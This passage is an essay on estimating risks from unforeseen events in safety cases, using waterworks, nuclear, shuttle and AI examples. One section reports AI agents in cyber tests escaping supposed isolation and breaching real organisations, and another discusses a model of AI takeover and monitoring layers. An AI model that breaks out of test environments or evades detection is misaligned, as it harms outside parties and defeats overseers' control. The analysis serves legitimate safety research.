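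When the evidence cuts across everything the person had considered, the rule requires only that anything with a probability of zero stays at zero. Piermont calls learning such evidence a paradigm shift.

A wrong delivery can be evidence of this kind. The wrong chemical could be in the tank whatever the flow, chlorine level and pump status, so learning that it is there contradicts part of every old outcome and confirms none of them completely. Extended Bayesianism then allows the engineers to adopt almost any new probabilities for the readings in their model. This seems right, because their old probabilities contained no information about what the readings would be with the wrong chemical in the tank.

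The catch-all is useful here because of the restriction on zeros. If the engineers had set aside some probability for "something else", they could assign part of it to a newly noticed hazard. Otherwise, the new hazard has to be a special case of one already on the list to receive any probability.

### How much harm to expect from something unforeseen

These rules concern the probability of unforeseen events, but a safety decision also depends on their consequences. People who compare options usually leave unforeseen events out. Robert Bordley noted in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events* (1993) that this is justified if an unforeseen event would be equally good or bad whichever option they chose, because it then cancels out of the comparison.

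Suppose the waterworks can dose chlorine automatically or keep an operator on site. The table gives the losses in arbitrary units.

| What happens | Automatic dosing | Operator on site |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0 | 1 |
| Overdose that the sensors detect | 100 | 20 |
| Overdose that the sensors miss | 1,000 | 400 |

If the yearly probability is 0.1% for an overdose that the sensors detect and 0.01% for one they miss, the expected loss is 0.2 with automatic dosing and about 1.06 with an operator, so automatic dosing looks better. An unforeseen event with a probability of 0.5% and a loss of 5,000 under either option would add 25 to both figures, and automatic dosing would still look better.

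But the operator might notice a strange smell or take a call from a customer, so the options probably don't turn out equally well. Bordley proposes valuing unforeseen events by their resemblance to foreseen ones. The analyst ranks the relevant characteristics by importance and, starting with the most important, finds the foreseen events that match the new one on as many characteristics as possible. If several events match equally well, the analyst averages their losses.

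For the waterworks, the characteristics could be first whether the water is poisonous and then whether the sensors detect it. A wrong delivery that leaves the readings normal matches the missed overdose on both, so its losses are 1,000 with automatic dosing and 400 with an operator. An unforeseen poisoning might instead make one sensor read high while the other reads normal. It matches the two overdoses only in being poisonous, so its losses are their averages, 550 and 210. If the engineers give such a poisoning a probability of 0.5%, the expected loss rises to about 2.9 with automatic dosing and 2.1 with an operator, and the operator becomes the better choice. The two options have equal expected losses at a probability of about 0.25%.

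This is a sensible way to make a choice, and Bordley presents it as a rule of thumb with obvious counterexamples. But it has weaknesses as a measure of danger. An average of foreseen losses cannot exceed the worst of them, whereas the unforeseen events that worry people most may be worse than anything on the list. An event that resembles nothing on the list still has no effect on the comparison, because Bordley assumes that all the options do equally well if it happens.

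Resemblance can also mislead, as it did at Lowermoor when the authority blamed the acid water on the lime plant.

Dropping out is also acceptable only when comparing options. An event that would poison the town under either option doesn't affect which one is better, but it does raise the probability of poisoning, which a safety bound is supposed to limit.

### Belief on the empty set

Bordley's method is closely related to the theory of belief functions, which the mathematician Glenn Shafer developed in the 1970s. A belief function can give weight, called mass, to a set of possibilities without dividing that weight among them. In Shafer's version, the masses add up to 1 and the empty set, which contains no possibilities, has zero mass. The researcher Philippe Smets allowed the empty set to have mass too. In one interpretation, this mass measures how strongly the evidence suggests that the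 truth is missing from the list of possibilities.

Suppose the engineers with the acid water consider only a lime fault and a faulty sensor. An inspection of the lime plant finds nothing wrong, which puts 0.9 on the sensor and leaves 0.1 on "either". A laboratory check finds the sensor accurate, which puts 0.9 on the lime plant and 0.1 on "either". Combining two independent pieces of evidence means multiplying their masses and giving each product to whatever possibilities both pieces allow:

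| Possibilities that both pieces of evidence allow | Mass |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Faulty sensor | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Lime fault | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Either | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |

Shafer's version deletes the 0.81 and scales up the rest, which gives about 0.47 each to the sensor and the lime fault and 0.05 to "either". The engineers would then see two equally supported explanations. Smets's version keeps the 0.81, so the engineers might start looking for a wrong delivery.

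This improves on a fixed reserve because the mass on the empty set grows as the evidence conflicts, and nobody has to invent a prediction for the catch-all. However, a laboratory mistake would produce the same conflict, and the calculation can't be used to distinguish the two explanations. Also, if a wrong delivery leaves every reading normal, the evidence all agrees and the mass on the empty set stays at zero.

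The empty set also doesn't help assess harm, because it contains no outcome that could be harmful or harmless. When someone must make a decision, Smets's method removes the mass on the empty set, scales up the rest and divides each remaining mass equally among the possibilities in its set. Bordley also removes the events that resemble nothing, so the least familiar dangers don't influence the choice in either method.

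### The size of the reserve and its share of harm

A catch-all includes the reserve in the calculation, and shaving off is a rule for moving probability from the reserve to a newly noticed possibility. For example, the waterworks has an in-model bound of 1 in a million and a reserve of 1 in 10,000, and it assumes that any event covered by the reserve would cause harm. An inspector notices the inlet on the contact tank, and the engineers put the yearly risk of a harmful wrong delivery at 4 in 100,000. They move this amount from the reserve to the model, so the reserve falls to 6 in 100,000 and the total stays the same. If they then lock the inlet and this removes the risk, the total falls by about 40%, as it should when they find and fix a hazard.

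The rule works only as long as the reserve lasts. A second discovery of the same size would leave 2 in 100,000, and a third would need more than that. The engineers would have to admit that the original reserve was too small and choose a new one. They cannot use shaving off to work out how large the new one should be, or even whether they should have raised the original reserve after the first discovery.

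Open-minded Bayesianism does not settle how much probability the catch-all should get either. Wenmackers and Romeijn count it as an advantage that their framework suits both a radical sceptic, who gives the catch-all nearly all the probability, and someone practically certain of the listed theories, who gives it an infinitesimal amount. Reverse Bayesianism and extended Bayesianism apply only after someone has noticed a new possibility. In Smets's version, the mass on the empty set depends on how far people trust each piece of evidence.

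Some authors derive the probability of the catch-all hypothesis from other judgements. In *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022), the probability that the next observation will be something new depends on two parameters, which an analyst can infer from the bets a person is willing to make. This method makes the person's opinion precise and consistent, but the probability still depends on that opinion.

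*A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (Dawid and Wells, 2024) examines how strongly physicists should believe in a theory that predicts a partner for every known particle. Dawid and Wells require priors for new theories to reflect the field's past success at building theories, and they rule out large, unjustified differences between priors. They grant that this still leaves a wide range of defensible beliefs.

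Only Bordley's method gives a figure for the harm, and only for events that resemble foreseen ones. An assessor who doubts the resemblance can assume that everything in the reserve is harmful, as the contamination model does, but the total risk then depends almost entirely on the size of the reserve.

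## Evidence on how much probability to reserve

The waterworks reserved a probability of 1 in 10,000 per year, but the engineers could not tell from any of the rules for handling a catch-all whether that was too much or too little. They could check it by counting past surprises or by comparing earlier risk estimates with what happened afterwards.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose an inspectorate has collected 500 incident reports from waterworks and sorted them into kinds, such as lime faults, burst mains and valves in the wrong position. Twelve of the kinds appear only once. The Good-Turing method estimates the probability that the next report will be of a new kind as the share of reports whose kind has appeared only once, which is 12/500, or 2.4%.

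The reason is that a report whose kind appears only once has no match among the other 499, so it would have surprised anyone who had read only those. This is true of 12 of the 500 reports. If the next report comes from the same source as the rest, it should be a surprise about 12 times in 500.

Alan Turing developed the method while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, as McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*. Part of each Enigma key was a three-letter sequence that someone picked from a book listing all such sequences in random order. People were more likely to pick some entries than others, such as one at the top of a page where the binding had creased. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the Germans had used the current sequence before. I. J. Good, who worked with him, published the analysis in 1953.

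Statisticians call the total probability of all unseen kinds the missing mass. On average, the Good-Turing estimate exceeds the missing mass by at most 1 divided by the number of reports, or 0.2 percentage points here. Engineers can use it without listing the unseen kinds or knowing how many there are, which is an advantage over the catch-all hypothesis, for which they had to invent a prediction.

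### How far off the estimate can be

An estimate that is nearly right on average can still be badly wrong for a particular pile of reports. McAllester and Schapire proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

missing mass ≤ G + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ) / m)

where G is the Good-Turing estimate and m is the number of reports. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the limit for the 500 reports is 0.024 + 0.413, or about 44%. One reason the limit is so loose is that it holds however the probability is spread over the kinds. Shrinking the added term to 1% would take about 850,000 reports, and shrinking it to one in a million would take about 85 trillion.

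Much of this looseness comes from the method of proof, but not all of it. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the average squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is about 0.61/n in the worst case, where n is the number of reports. For 500 reports, this means a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is larger than the 2.4% estimate. The paper also proves that no method can reduce the worst-case error below about 2.2 points.

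Safety engineers also need the ratio of the estimate to the true probability to be close to one, because a risk of one in 10,000 is very different from one in a million. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator can guarantee this, even with unlimited data, without assumptions about how the probabilities are distributed. Suppose nearly all incidents belong to a few common kinds, and a single unseen kind has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Then 500 reports will almost certainly include no kind that appears just once, so the estimate will be zero.

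### A record without surprises

If engineers already have a world model, it is simpler to count how often events fall outside it. If the chance of such an event in each trial is u, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − u)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when u is about 3/n, so after n trials with no such event, the 95% upper limit on u is about 3/n.

One trial could be one year of operation at one waterworks. The last column of the table assumes that 1,000 similar waterworks pool their records.

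| Trials without a surprise | 95% upper limit on u | Time needed by 1,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30 years |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 3,000 years |

The 3/n limit is much tighter than the limit on the missing mass because the engineers decide in advance what counts as a surprise, whereas the unseen kinds in a Good-Turing estimate depend on which reports happen to arrive.

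A large industry could gather enough experience to support a reserve of 1 in 10,000, but a single company could not. Experience could support a reserve of 1 in a million only for something that happens very often, such as commercial flights.

### Changing conditions, categories and unnoticed surprises

Both methods assume that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the next case resembles past cases as closely as they resemble each other. The new haulier at the waterworks breaks this assumption, and so does an inspectorate that does its job well. If the inspectorate eliminates each hazard after the first incident it causes, all later incidents will be of new kinds, and 2.4% would be a very poor estimate of the share that are new, although there may be fewer incidents overall.

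The assumption fails most seriously when something searches for gaps. A burglar looks for a way into a building that the owner has not blocked, rather than choosing at random from the ways earlier burglars used. An AI system could search for weaknesses in the same way, and a more capable successor may find routes that the earlier system could not. Three million harmless trials with the earlier system would then provide little evidence about its successor.

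The Good-Turing estimate also depends on how people sort the reports into kinds. If they sort by date and driver's name, all 500 reports are unique and the estimate is 100%. If the only kinds are "equipment fault" and "human error", the estimate is zero. A sensible rule for safety work would be to treat two incidents as the same kind if the same safeguard would have prevented both. Even with this rule, careful inspectors could disagree about many of the reports.

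Finally, a surprise enters the record only if someone notices it. If nobody at Lowermoor had checked the level in the storage tank, staff might have recorded the incident as another lime fault. New kinds of event are especially easy to miss because staff try familiar explanations first. The number of kinds that appear once will therefore tend to be too low, and a record may show no surprises partly because nobody looked for them.

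### From novelty to harm

The 2.4% figure is the chance that the next incident is of a new kind, and most new kinds of incident don't poison anyone. It corresponds to u in the earlier formula for a region outside the model. The assessor still needs a value for q, the probability of harm when something new happens.

Suppose the 500 reports contain 100 kinds of incident, and none of them harmed anyone the first time it appeared. Applying the 3/n limit to these 100 first appearances gives a q of at most about 3%. The chance that the next report describes a new kind of incident that harmed someone is then around 0.024 × 0.03, or 0.07%. If the inspectorate receives 50 reports a year, that is about 3.6% per year across all the works it covers, or about 1 in 28,000 per works if it covers 1,000. However, the kinds that have not yet appeared are probably rarer than those that have, and they may be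 more dangerous.

It is often better to count harm directly. Suppose 1,000 waterworks have each run for 50 years, with one poisoning among them. The 95% upper limit for one event in n years is about 4.7/n, compared with 3/n for no events, so 50,000 years of operation give a limit just under 1 in 10,000 per year. This would support the reserve in the waterworks example, because the count includes poisonings from causes that nobody had listed. But those waterworks had human operators or simple controllers. One run by an AI that orders its own chemicals is not obviously comparable, and the engineers would have to argue separately that the AI adds no new ways to cause harm.

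### A fault tree with missing branches

When there are no suitable counts, assessors have to judge how much their own analysis leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested how well people do this, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) summarized the results.

In one experiment, college students saw a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many of the delays came from each branch. Other students saw a tree with three of the six main branches missing. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have grown by the shares of the missing branches.

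The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

| Group | Branches removed | Given to "all other problems" | Should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

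The students moved most of the missing probability to the branches they could still see. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43% in the group that saw no starting or ignition branch. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures of any kind less likely. An incomplete list in a safety case could therefore make the total risk look smaller as well as distort its parts.

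Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which seems a little harsh. With the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability to "all other problems", and the students only 16%. Still, the mechanics' figure for "all other problems" was half of what it should have been.

The instructions may have contributed to the effect. They described the listed branches as "major deficiencies" and added that these probably did not cover all possibilities. A student could reasonably infer that anything left out was minor. This explanation is weaker for the mechanics, who knew that cars have ignition systems.

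The experiment measured how people judge causes that they already know about but don't see on the page. Anyone in it could have remembered that batteries go flat. People would have nothing to remember about causes that nobody has thought of, so there is no reason to expect them to judge those better. But these results don't justify tripling every reserve, because the size of the error depended on which branches the researchers removed, and nobody knows which branches are missing from a real safety case.

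### Odds of a million to one

People who put very small probabilities on being wrong are usually overconfident. In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more common and stated the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, 87% at 10,000 to 1, and 90% at 1,000,000 to 1 or more. A 20-minute lecture on probability helped only somewhat. Most participants were willing to bet money on their odds and lost.

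On general-knowledge questions, answers given at odds of a million to one were right 94% of the time. The questions did not involve engineering analysis, so the result has only limited use for safety cases. It does show that an assessor's feeling of million-to-one certainty is poor evidence that the chance of a mistake is that small.

Experts can have the same problem in their own field. Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. But they were all predicting the same embankment, so one unusual feature of the clay could have misled everyone, much as one missing variable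 can undermine several safety arguments at once.

Counting past failures can be a useful check on this type of confidence. After the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed engineers who had been completely certain they had solved the problems that arose during construction. At the time, engineers did not usually calculate a failure probability for a new dam, although about 1 in 300 failed when the reservoir first filled.

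### Calculated and observed reactor accidents

Nuclear power is the best test of calculated risks, because engineers have published many estimates and reactors have run for decades. The standard method is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which engineers list the ways an accident could start, trace what happens if each safety system works or fails, and add up the frequencies of the paths that damage the reactor core.

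*Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a report by the American advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year as a typical calculated rate of accidents with core damage, or one in about 26,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate we would expect about 0.8 such accidents. There have been three well-known ones, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down. If the calculated figure applied to every reactor, the chance of at least three accidents would be about 4%.

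The observed rate is therefore about four times the calculated one, or nearly seven times if we count each of the three Fukushima reactors. Some early and experimental reactors also had partial meltdowns, so a broader definition would widen the gap. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) notes that there is no authoritative and complete public record of nuclear accidents. Using a record pieced together from published sources, it estimates a 14% chance of at least one accident on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima in any five years. At a constant rate, this would mean one such accident worldwide about every 33 years.

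Some calculated figures for newer designs are much lower. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, an article from the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, reports that the French company Areva estimated one core-damage accident per 1.6 million years for each of its EPR reactors. By the 3/n limit, confirming this would take 4.8 million reactor-years without an accident, or about 11,000 years with 440 reactors. The same article cites researchers who found that statistical studies had "almost universally" concluded that PRA badly underestimates the risk.

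The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) disputes comparisons of this kind. Its staff point out that a count of past accidents is evidence about future ones only if the plants are exchangeable. They consider this false because risk depends heavily on the details of each plant and because operators have made major improvements in response to accidents and to PRAs. This is a fair objection to using the world average for a particular modern reactor, but it does not show that the calculated figure is right. If past accidents are no evidence about a new design, the record can't be used to find what its PRA has left out, and people have to trust the analysts' list.

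The improvements may also hide how incomplete the earlier lists were. In 1975 a single fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their electrical cables were too close together. If each system had, for illustration, a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, an analyst who treated the failures as independent would put the chance of losing all five at 1 in 10 billion. Engineers can now add fires to their models, but some of them realized how much fires mattered only after this one.

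Some accidents came from events that the model included. Engineers at Fukushima knew about tsunamis but assumed they would be smaller. Wrong parameters, wrong theories and missing events all contribute to the gap between calculated and observed rates, so the gap cannot provide a separate figure for missing events. This matters less for a reserve that covers any flaw in a safety argument.

In 1978, official reviewers of the first comprehensive reactor PRA similarly wrote that they were "certain that the error bands are understated" but could not tell by how much. They blamed inadequate data and poor statistics, among other things.

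### How the US nuclear regulator treats omissions

The NRC calls doubt about causes missing from a PRA "completeness uncertainty", and its guidance distinguishes omissions that analysts know about from those they do not.

Analysts know about many of the gaps in a PRA. A plant may have no earthquake model, or its PRA may leave out accidents during shutdown. Sometimes analysts think a cause, such as fires started by earthquakes, is negligible and not worth the effort of modelling. For other effects, such as ageing equipment or company organization, experts have not agreed on a method. An operator who wants to use the PRA to support a decision must either add the missing part or do a bounding analysis, which uses pessimistic assumptions to show that the missing part cannot contribute much to the risk.

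Suppose a PRA leaves out aircraft crashes. If records show that a crash on the site has a frequency of at most one in 10 million per year, the analysts can assume that every crash melts the core and add one in 10 million per year to the total core-melt frequency, without modeling a crash in detail. But they can do this only if they have thought of aircraft.

The NRC does not ask for a number for unknown omissions and relies on other methods, such as safety margins. A pipe that can withstand twice the expected pressure may survive an unforeseen cause of high pressure. The NRC also describes programmes of monitoring, feedback and corrective action that can reveal such omissions later.

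The calculated frequency that regulators compare with their guidelines is normally an average over the analysts' uncertainty. In an example from the NRC staff, analysts are 90% sure that the core-damage frequency lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The median is 10⁻⁵, but the average is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ because the high values raise it. The average therefore allows for some error, but only for the uncertainty that the analysts put into the distribution, which doesn't include unknown causes.

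The regulator also wants PRAs to be realistic, with any caution added when people make decisions. Its advisory committee warned in 1991 that adding caution to both the PRA and the decision could lead to self-deception or wasted resources. Much the same reasoning supports reporting an in-model bound and a reserve separately. The nuclear system, however, allows for unknown causes mostly through thicker walls and spare pumps rather than a probability.

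### The Space Shuttle

The gap was far wider for the Space Shuttle. Price contrasted the managers' target of 1 in 100,000 with the engineers' estimate of about 1 in 100. NASA flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68.

If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, as the managers estimated, the chance of losing two or more shuttles would have been about 1 in 1.1 million. With the engineers' figure it would have been about 39%. Two accidents are too few to measure the rate precisely, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 5% per flight. But even the bottom of that range is nearly 200 times the managers' figure.

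This is strong evidence that a number in an official document can be wrong by a factor of 1,000, but weaker evidence about unrepresented events, because people at NASA had already described the hazards that destroyed both shuttles. A rubber seal failed on *Challenger* in cold weather, and engineers had warned about the seals. Foam from the fuel tank broke *Columbia*'s wing, and foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights. The organization did not take either hazard seriously enough. The 1 in 100,000 figure was also a goal rather than the output of a detailed model that anyone could audit.

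The engineers' estimate was close to the observed rate, so some people in the organization could judge the risk fairly well. An outside assessor might therefore learn more by asking such people than by adding a standard reserve to the managers' figure. However, the right group is easier to identify after the accidents than before. In 1985, someone outside NASA would have seen two figures a thousand times apart and about 20 successful flights, too few to rule out a risk of 10% by the 3/n limit.

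### Failures that people remember

All these examples could make risk estimates look less reliable than they are, because people remember the ones that went badly wrong. There are books about *Challenger* and Chernobyl, but hardly anyone writes about a safety case that put the risk of an accident at 1 in 10,000 and was followed by 30 years without one.

The same thing happens with causes of death. Slovic and colleagues report that two American newspapers published more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases, although diseases killed about 16 times as many people. Readers' estimates of the death toll from each cause were similarly distorted. Someone who collects failed safety estimates from memory is prone to the same kind of distortion.

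To correct for this, we need to know how many estimates people made, not just how many failed. Suppose six accidents have happened at sites whose safety cases claimed a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. If there were 200 such sites over ten years, we would expect 0.2 accidents, so six would mean the claimed risk was too low by a factor of 30. If there were 200,000 sites over the same period, we would expect 200 accidents, so six would mean the claimed risk was far too high.

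The shuttle and reactor records are better than a list of anecdotes in this respect because they include every flight and nearly every year of operation. But people still chose these two industries as examples partly because they had famous accidents. A rate calculated just after an accident will also usually be too high. At the end of 2010, there had been one accident on the scale of Chernobyl in more than fifty years of nuclear power. A few months later there had been two, and many researchers started counting then.

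Fear of omissions can also make a reserve too large. In the 1970s, leading scientists suggested that newly created organisms might escape from laboratories. As people discussed the danger, many forgot that it was hypothetical, and the scientists soon regretted mentioning it. An assessor who has just read several accident reports could similarly reserve too much probability.

Even after allowing for selection, the evidence counts against a reserve of one in a million for a new and complicated system. Nobody has shown that safety arguments in general are that reliable, and the estimates in these cases were wrong by factors ranging from about two for the mechanics to more than a thousand for NASA's managers. This evidence is not enough to determine the correct reserve. A reserve of 1 in 10,000 for the waterworks could be about right, but the best support for it would be decades of records from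 similar works, not an average of these factors.

### AI agents that reached outside systems

The AI industry has also been surprised when test environments that people assumed were isolated from the outside world turned out not to be. In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing agents for cyber skills when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents were supposed to be isolated. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests.

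Neither company appears to have published a numerical limit on the probability that isolation would fail, so the incidents do not refute a calculated bound in the way that the shuttle losses refuted the estimate of 1 in 100,000. They do show how such a bound could have been wrong. A world model of a sealed test would contain only the systems inside it. An attack on a real company would have no probability in the model, and a verifier could correctly prove that, within the model, the agents harm nobody.

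Long before 2026, security engineers had considered that agents might escape from tests, so people could have described this kind of event in advance. The weak point was an assumption about the setup, which someone could have checked separately.

These incidents are not enough to estimate a reliable rate. Outsiders do not know how many tests the companies ran, so they cannot calculate the share that led to incidents. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they shared one environment and communicated with each other, so they are closer to one surprise than to hundreds. The models also change every few months, and a test that safely contained last year's model may not contain a newer one.

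The incidents also show how the choice of categories affects the Good-Turing estimate. If an analyst files them all under "isolation failed", that category has appeared several times and adds nothing to the estimate. If the analyst files each one by the route the agents took, some may count as new categories. The broader category is more useful for deciding whether to trust the next claim of isolation, and the narrower ones are more useful for estimating whether the next escape will use a route that engineers have already closed.

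### Omitted causes in models of AI risk

Quantitative models of risk from AI face the same question about what they leave out. One recent model, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, concerns the risk that AI destroys humanity. It has four layers of protection, and humanity survives if any of them works:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
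- Extremely powerful systems have goals that prevent them from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The 50% figures only illustrate how the model works.

Cappelen and his co-authors briefly suggest adding a catch-all for "other survival stories". In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that nobody can calibrate it. If the catch-all also has a 50% chance of failing, the probability of destruction halves to about 3.1%. If it instead contains four separate survival stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the probability falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a number or even a range, so the model can provide only a probability conditional on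 it.

Unlike the catch-alls in safety cases, this one covers unknown ways to survive, so including it can only lower the estimated risk. A catch-all for unknown causes of disaster would raise the estimate. It would cover, for example, disasters involving weaker systems, which the model's first layer leaves out by assuming that humanity is safe as long as AI does not become extremely powerful. A forecaster who adds a catch-all only for ways to survive will underestimate the risk if the model omits important causes of disaster.

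The layers may also be related in ways that the model leaves out. Grossi points out that people would probably use AI to monitor other AI. If nobody can build AI with safe goals, those monitoring tools can't be trusted either. If half of the ways to keep control depend on such tools, the last layer's chance of working falls from 50% to 25% once the third has failed, and the probability of destruction rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. If a further share of the methods depends on a successful ban, the probability of destruction rises to about 10.4%. Both increases come entirely from connections between layers already in the model.

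Grossi's argument against calibrating the catch-all is persuasive for a one-off event such as human extinction, because there is no record of similar cases. It is less persuasive for narrower risks that companies can observe repeatedly, such as whether an agent leaves its test environment. A company could publish how many tests it runs and in how many something happened that its threat model had not included. Outsiders, who now don't know the number of tests, could then calculate how often such events occur in testing, although this would not settle how the next model will behave.

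Some omissions in AI risk assessments are already visible and do not need a catch-all. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models. The US nuclear regulator would call this a known gap, so the company could add a model of cyberattacks or try to set a pessimistic upper limit on their contribution to the risk. That limit would be harder to justify than the one for aircraft crashes, because there are long records of where aircraft crash but very few records of what the newest AI agents do.

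## Monitoring, restricting and capping when no probability can be given

When records are too sparse to justify a reserve, engineers can make safety depend less on the reserve. They can monitor whether the model's assumptions still hold, restrict what the system does and where it operates, or cap how much anyone can lose. Monitoring and restriction make it less likely that an unrepresented event leads to harm. A cap limits the size of the harm, and engineers can set one without knowing the event's probability.

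### Splitting the risk into three parts

A run-time monitor checks the world model's assumptions while the system is operating. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest disabling an AI system if there are signs that its world model is inaccurate. They also want a trustworthy backup that brings the system to a safe state, since switching off the controller of a moving self-driving car, for example, would be dangerous. The car's backup makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings and has a smaller specification to meet, which might only require stopping at the roadside without hitting anyone.

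Let the model's domain be the conditions in which the model is adequate. In any year, conditions either stay in the domain, leave it without the monitor detecting this, or leave it and set off the monitor. If they stay, the in-model bound p applies. If they leave undetected, we assume the worst, which is that harm follows. If the monitor detects the departure, harm follows only if the fallback fails or comes too late. Adding these up gives

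P(harm) ≤ p + P(leaves undetected) + P(leaves detected, but the fallback fails or comes too late)

If u is the probability of leaving the domain, d is the share of departures that the monitor detects, and f is the share of detected departures in which the fallback fails, then

P(harm) ≤ p + u(1 − d) + udf

Without a monitor, d is zero and the bound is p + u, as before. The in-model bound also has to cover false alarms, because the fallback can do harm. For example, a false alarm could shut off water that the fire brigade may need.

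Suppose the waterworks tests the acidity and conductivity of the contact tank before each dose of chlorine. If either is outside its normal range, a valve closes and the town draws on a separate reservoir. In the table, p is one in a million, u is one in 10,000 and f is 1%. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Departures detected (d) | Leaves undetected | Detected, but fallback fails | Upper bound on harm |
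|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 90% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 99% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100% | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

A monitor that detects 99% of departures lowers the bound by a factor of about 34. But d is the share of all departures that the monitor detects, including those nobody has thought of. The engineers can measure how often the test detects a wrong delivery by trying it on samples of other chemicals. Suppose wrong deliveries make up 40% of departures, and the test detects 99% of them and none of the other departures. The bound is then about 6.2 × 10⁻⁵, and a perfect test for wrong deliveries would lower it only to about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵.

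The fallback also has to act in time. At Lowermoor, customers began to complain a little over two hours after the tanker driver finished unloading, so a test every six hours might have found the chemical only after people had drunk it. The water authority also misread the cause and made the contamination worse. An automatic acidity valve would avoid that mistake because it closes whether or not anyone has explained the reading.

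The engineers should estimate f for the conditions in which the fallback would be needed. A valve that closes reliably in weekly tests may fail during a power cut, and the same power cut could have taken the works outside the model's domain.

### What theory says about detecting novelty

People can set the normal range for an acidity test by hand, but for complicated inputs such as camera images, a machine learning system has to learn what is normal. In out-of-distribution detection, the system trains only on familiar data and then has to flag inputs from a different source, such as images of a type of object absent from the training data.

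*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that in several settings no algorithm can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs reliably. The simplest obstacle is overlap. If a normal day and a poisoning can produce exactly the same readings, no rule based on those readings can always tell them apart.

A detector of novel data can make mistakes even when familiar and novel data never overlap. Suppose it has trained on a thousand normal acidity readings. The values between those readings might also be normal, or some of them might occur only when something is wrong. Either case could have produced the same thousand readings, so the detector behaves identically in both and makes mistakes in at least one.

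Detecting novel inputs becomes possible under extra assumptions. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) showed that when familiar and novel data do not overlap, a standard type of neural network can learn to detect novelty only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital inputs always meet this condition, but it helps little in practice because there are far too many possible images. Fang and colleagues conclude that people should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

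*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a more optimistic result. It confirms that a lack of overlap between familiar and novel data is not enough to make detection learnable, even with no limit on the amount of training data. But detection is learnable if there is a known minimum gap between the two. The detector can then accept any input whose distance to the nearest training example is smaller than the gap, and flag everything else. It never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer with more familiar training data.

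These results concern guarantees, so a particular detector may work well without one. To use the minimum gap in a safety case, though, engineers would have to show that every dangerous event, including those nobody has thought of, changes the readings by at least that much. A wrong delivery that leaves every reading normal violates this assumption.

### How well detectors perform

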